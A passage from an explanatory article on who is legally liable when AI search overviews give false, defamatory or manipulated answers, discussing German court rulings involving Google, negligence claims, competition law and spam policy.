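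If the law protected search engines as intermediaries, they would face much less of this pressure, and their answers could keep covering complaints, accusations and unflattering facts that a cautious company would leave out. This works tolerably when the engine repeats a page accurately, because the injured person can sue the page's author, though the author may be anonymous or abroad, and the overview may have shown the claim to people who would never have seen the page. When the engine itself makes the mistake, the injured person would be left to sue an author who did nothing wrong.

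A duty to check an overview only after someone complains about it would fall between the two. The Munich court considered such a rule for Google but didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained. Google had notice in the Aachen case too, so neither case tests what happens when nobody has complained. The Munich court did, however, reject the idea that Google need only act on obvious violations. Grünecker expects the duty to investigate complaints to matter more to search companies than whose words an overview contains.

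Such a rule seems the most workable option, provided the company actually compares the text with its sources. But people can't complain about an answer they have never seen, and answers differ between users and from one minute to the next. The rule would also attract complaints from people who want to hide the truth, such as dishonest traders, and a company that receives thousands of complaints may find it cheaper to delete the text than to investigate which are valid.

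### Errors outside defamation

Most wrong answers defame nobody. The advice to put glue on pizza didn't damage anyone's reputation, nor does a wrong opening date for a museum or a misleading range for a blood test. A patient harmed by a wrong answer would need another kind of claim, such as negligence, and would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that the answer caused the injury. If a million people each lose a few minutes or a few euros to an error, hardly any of them will have a reason to sue.

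Businesses may also be able to use competition law, though this would not help a patient who believed a false overview. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected an application by plastic surgeons who objected to an overview about penis enlargement, finding the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. But the judges thought it entirely possible that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, given Google's dominance in search and the visits that overviews take from other websites. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* notes that this would let companies use competition law against false AI text.

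Defamation law often doesn't cover manipulated answers either, because many of them flatter someone. If a clinic tricks an engine into recommending it, better clinics lose patients, but the answer contains no statement about them. The women who looked up the supposed 49ers player read a false statement that helped him, but they had no defamation claim because the statement wasn't about them. They could sue him for fraud, but that would help only if he still had some of their money. Google can remove a manipulator's pages under its spam policy, but that doesn't compensate anyone who has already relied on the answer.

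If someone plants a lie about a rival, the rival has a defamation claim. Under the Munich approach, a court could order the search company to stop repeating the lie, even if the engine copied it accurately and the company was deceived too, because the injunction doesn't require fault. If the company had intermediary protection, the rival would have to find whoever planted the lie.
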